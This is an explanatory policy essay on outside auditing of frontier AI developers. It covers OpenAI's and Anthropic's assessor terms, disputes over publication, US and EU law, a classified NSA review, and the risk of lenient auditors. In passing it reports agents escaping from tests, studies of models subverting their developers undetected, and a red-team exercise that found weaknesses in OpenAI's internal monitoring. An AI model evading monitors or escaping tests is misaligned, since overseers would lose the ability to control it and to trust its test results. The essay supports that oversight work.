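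None of OpenAI's four assessors is responsible for checking whether a model has crossed a High or Critical threshold, or whether those thresholds are set at the right level. thezvi also complains that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. To assess capability, OpenAI still relies on ordinary external evaluations, such as Irregular's and SecureBio's evaluations of Astra.

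The alignment work still bears on thresholds indirectly. If Apollo found that a model could subvert its developers undetected, readers would have reason to doubt every low score the model had received on a capability test. Monitoring is also one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release Astra. The follow-on study that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027 is the most directly relevant to thresholds, because it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

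GovAI's paper also prioritizes other areas over thresholds: the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and alignment. These priorities are understandable after a summer in which agents escaped from tests, but they mean that a company could adopt the whole recommendation and still have nobody from outside examining its cut-off scores.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewing Risk Reports

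Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and is significantly redacted. A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's board, its chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding.

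The Trust can also request a review at any time. Otherwise, the reviews by METR and SecureBio are voluntary, because Anthropic says no model has crossed the AI research threshold. Even if a model reached CB-2 and Anthropic redacted most of the biological chapter, that would not trigger the compulsory review.

The terms are good when the rule applies. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The review must cover the strength of the report's reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims, and whether the public redactions matter to that disagreement. The reviewer can publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, except confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

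Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also warns against teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" Anthropic and similar companies. METR would probably meet these requirements, though much of its reputation comes from the access these companies give it.

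The policy calls for public comments within 30 days but doesn't require the company to wait for them. METR's two reviews of the August report weren't compulsory and came out at least seven and nine weeks after it. In between, METR published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party check about once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether a Risk Report came out on time, but not whether its determination was right.

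### The dispute over publication

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In mid-October, Reuters cited two unnamed people who knew about the talks as saying that as recently as 5 October both companies had been asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

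Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models work. That matches the tiers it announced days later. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions.

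Both companies worried that assessors would carry secrets to rivals. The worry has some basis, since METR now works with both. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But some secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computation spent on eliciting a model's abilities is commercially sensitive, but readers need it to interpret a low score.

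*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Such a delay is standard practice for software flaws and makes sense for a weakness in a safeguard. It is harder to defend when the assessor finds that a threshold is badly placed, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that.

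Pressure can also affect a report even when the company has no veto over it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

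In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI allowed the publication, which is evidence against the idea that it suppresses anything embarrassing. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, so that publication wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill.

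### Three dismissals and a pledge

Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in investigating the break-in. thezvi reports that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside investigators.

A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but outsiders can't judge whether these dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and with whom. Whether or not they were fair, the dismissals may harm future audits, because an employee who isn't sure what counts as inappropriate sharing will tell an assessor less.

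All three argue that OpenAI is retreating from Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". The NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Korbak calling the promise "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

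The main complaint is about contact with staff. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word. It has to establish the fact independently, perhaps from logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the findings. This is a real protection, but it helps only if someone speaks up, and employees may stay silent if they know OpenAI will hear about the conversation.

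Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but its account of the assessment terms agrees with other reports.

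OpenAI answers that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI says the pilot supports its commitments under the White House accord, which commits it to much less than Altman promised.

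OpenAI hasn't met the pledge so far. An employee can ordinarily talk to colleagues and read their messages. OpenAI also concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. The pilot could still produce valuable findings, and a later phase could come closer to the pledge. Anthropic has come much closer with METR, though only for six people from that one organisation.

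### What the law requires

A law can require an outside auditor to check whether a developer followed its own framework, or whether the framework's thresholds are sound. The two kinds of audit can reach opposite findings. Suppose Egret's developer had set a cut-off of 95 in its framework and released Egret without special safeguards after it scored 90. An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong, but one judging the threshold would ask why the developer chose 95.

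| Text | Force | What an outsider must judge |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nothing; it doesn't require an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Nothing; it doesn't require an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Probably compliance with the developer's own framework |
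| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Bill; developers would opt in | Whether a developer meets the standards of a private body that the state has approved |
| California AB 1405, in its 2025 text | Bill | Nothing about developers; it would regulate the auditors |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | What a model can do, in tests by outside evaluators |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal bill, as of August 2026 | Depends on the final text |

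Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. It describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The National Law Review points out that the one-page text sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A developer could satisfy the accord with a private report that doesn't mention a capability threshold, written by a firm of its choice.

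The accord may still be enforceable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against companies that break their public promises. That would work best for specific promises. It would be easy to show that a company never hired an auditor but hard to show that its controls weren't "robust", and the Institute itself asks who would decide what that word means.

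SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Both require developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so a company can comply by accurately describing a modest arrangement. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Those audits would have checked whether developers complied with their own protocols, so Illinois's audits are likely to do the same. A compliance audit could still help a little with thresholds, because the auditor can report any sentence that is too vague to tell whether the company followed it.

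SB 813 goes furthest towards letting outsiders judge a threshold. As introduced, it would have let state-approved private organisations certify developers against standards of acceptable risk, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A developer could have failed certification for setting its thresholds too high. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct.

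Companies that sign the EU code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for an evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators don't have to assess whether the company set its risk tiers appropriately. But signatories give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so a regulator has a formal way to challenge a threshold.

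The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would combine transparency duties, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The bill sets its coverage threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, so it has the drawbacks of any compute threshold.

Courts may see more than auditors do, because a plaintiff can demand documents that the company would rather not share, and none of OpenAI's assessors can. However, a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November agreements, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

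### The classified benchmark

The US government has started to develop its own threshold. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to create a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The tests are classified, and the White House says it will keep the framework secret too.

Outsiders can't check how this threshold was calibrated, because the government hasn't published the capability that triggers a review, the cut-off scores or the evidence it needs before the NSA's director decides that a model is covered. Even the developer may not know before training ends whether the rules will apply to its model. By contrast, OpenAI published enough about Astra's biology tests for outsiders to redo some of the arithmetic.

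There are good reasons to classify the tests. Companies can't train a model to pass questions they have never seen, and government testers can use secrets that no company may hold. Those testers could therefore check whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI can't do properly. The government also doesn't profit when a model goes on sale.

None of this requires the written threshold to be secret. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points to export controls, where the government for decades published the encryption strength or computing performance at which the rules applied to a product but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that the government publish the categories of capability that count, the standard of evidence, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and the outcomes. It would also give written reasons for each decision, and a model could go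 on sale by default when the review period ran out.

This process already has large consequences, yet it is hard to inspect. De Mooy reports that in the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access, and nobody had published how the government chose them. Participation is formally voluntary, but a developer that has seen a competitor's models shut down may feel compelled to take part. The administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

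A company could soon announce that its model passed the government's review. Buyers might find that reassuring, but without a published threshold they couldn't tell what the review required or whether the model had barely passed.

### The credit-rating objection

Under a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom, the government would license private bodies to certify AI developers against government standards, and developers who opted in would get partial protection from liability. SB 813 took a similar approach. Scholl criticizes Fathom's proposal in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, arguing that AI auditors would become lenient to keep clients, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to grade bundles of loans, and if an agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor.

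The argument has these steps:

1. Developers choose and pay their auditors, and can replace them.
2. A strict auditor therefore loses clients to a lenient one.
3. Penalties for a bad audit come late and are small compared with the fees.
4. Customers don't correct this, because much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people.

The third step has some support from accounting. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of only $745,000. AI auditors' errors could also take longer to discover than those of rating agencies. Bad loans eventually default, which shows everyone that the rating was wrong. A false claim that a model is below a biological threshold might have no visible result for years, and the first could be an attack, so reputation would discipline auditors very slowly.

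The first two steps don't describe METR well, because it has its own funds and it criticised the evidence in each of the Anthropic reports it had reviewed by May. But METR depends on access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's worry about deterring developers is a mild case of the same pressure. A nonprofit can therefore have a version of the rating agencies' problem even if it charges no fees.

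The Cato Institute defends letting companies choose their auditors. It argues that government licensing has its own failures, and that a knowledgeable private auditor leaves a record that helps courts tell recklessness from an honest accident. The point about the record seems right, but only if the auditor was free to write down what it found. The argument is also stronger for a company choosing among several good auditors than for one looking for the most lenient.

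Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Suppose five bodies can audit a developer and one is lenient. A developer that picks its own auditor can use the lenient one every year. If a regulator draws lots each year, the chance of the developer getting the lenient one three years running is less than 1 per cent. But few organisations can assess biological weapons risk. If there are only two and one is lenient, the chance is 12.5 per cent. Scholl objects that random assignment also removes the reward for being a better auditor, since better auditors wouldn't get more work, and competition to improve the tests was the main attraction of Fathom's plan.

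Another remedy is a body that inspects the auditors. Congress created one for accounting in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission has had to examine the rating agencies every year. Whether an inspector deters leniency depends on how often it catches it and what it can do then. Say an auditor earns $1 million a year from each of five developers, and one of them will leave unless the auditor goes easy on it. A fine of $745,000 is less than that client's fee for a year, so leniency pays even if the inspector always notices. If the inspector can take away the auditor's licence, $5 million a year is at stake, and leniency stops paying once the chance of detection is above one in five. (These figures, apart from the fine, are invented and count one year's fees only.)

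Catching one lenient audit in five seems feasible in financial auditing, where an inspector can compare the auditor's papers with invoices and bank records. An inspector of AI audits could check whether the auditor asked for the transcripts and the list of test runs, and whether its conclusion follows from them, but would have no record showing whether the model lacks the capability. The inspector could, however, test the auditors by training a model with a harmless hidden skill and seeing which of them find it. Auditors who repeatedly missed the skill would be poor judges of whether a model is below its threshold, regardless of who paid them.

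Under either remedy, a developer can still withdraw an auditor's access after a harsh report. Preventing that would take a legal right of entry that the developer could not deny to auditors it dislikes. The accord contains no such right, and METR has six desks at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to provide them.
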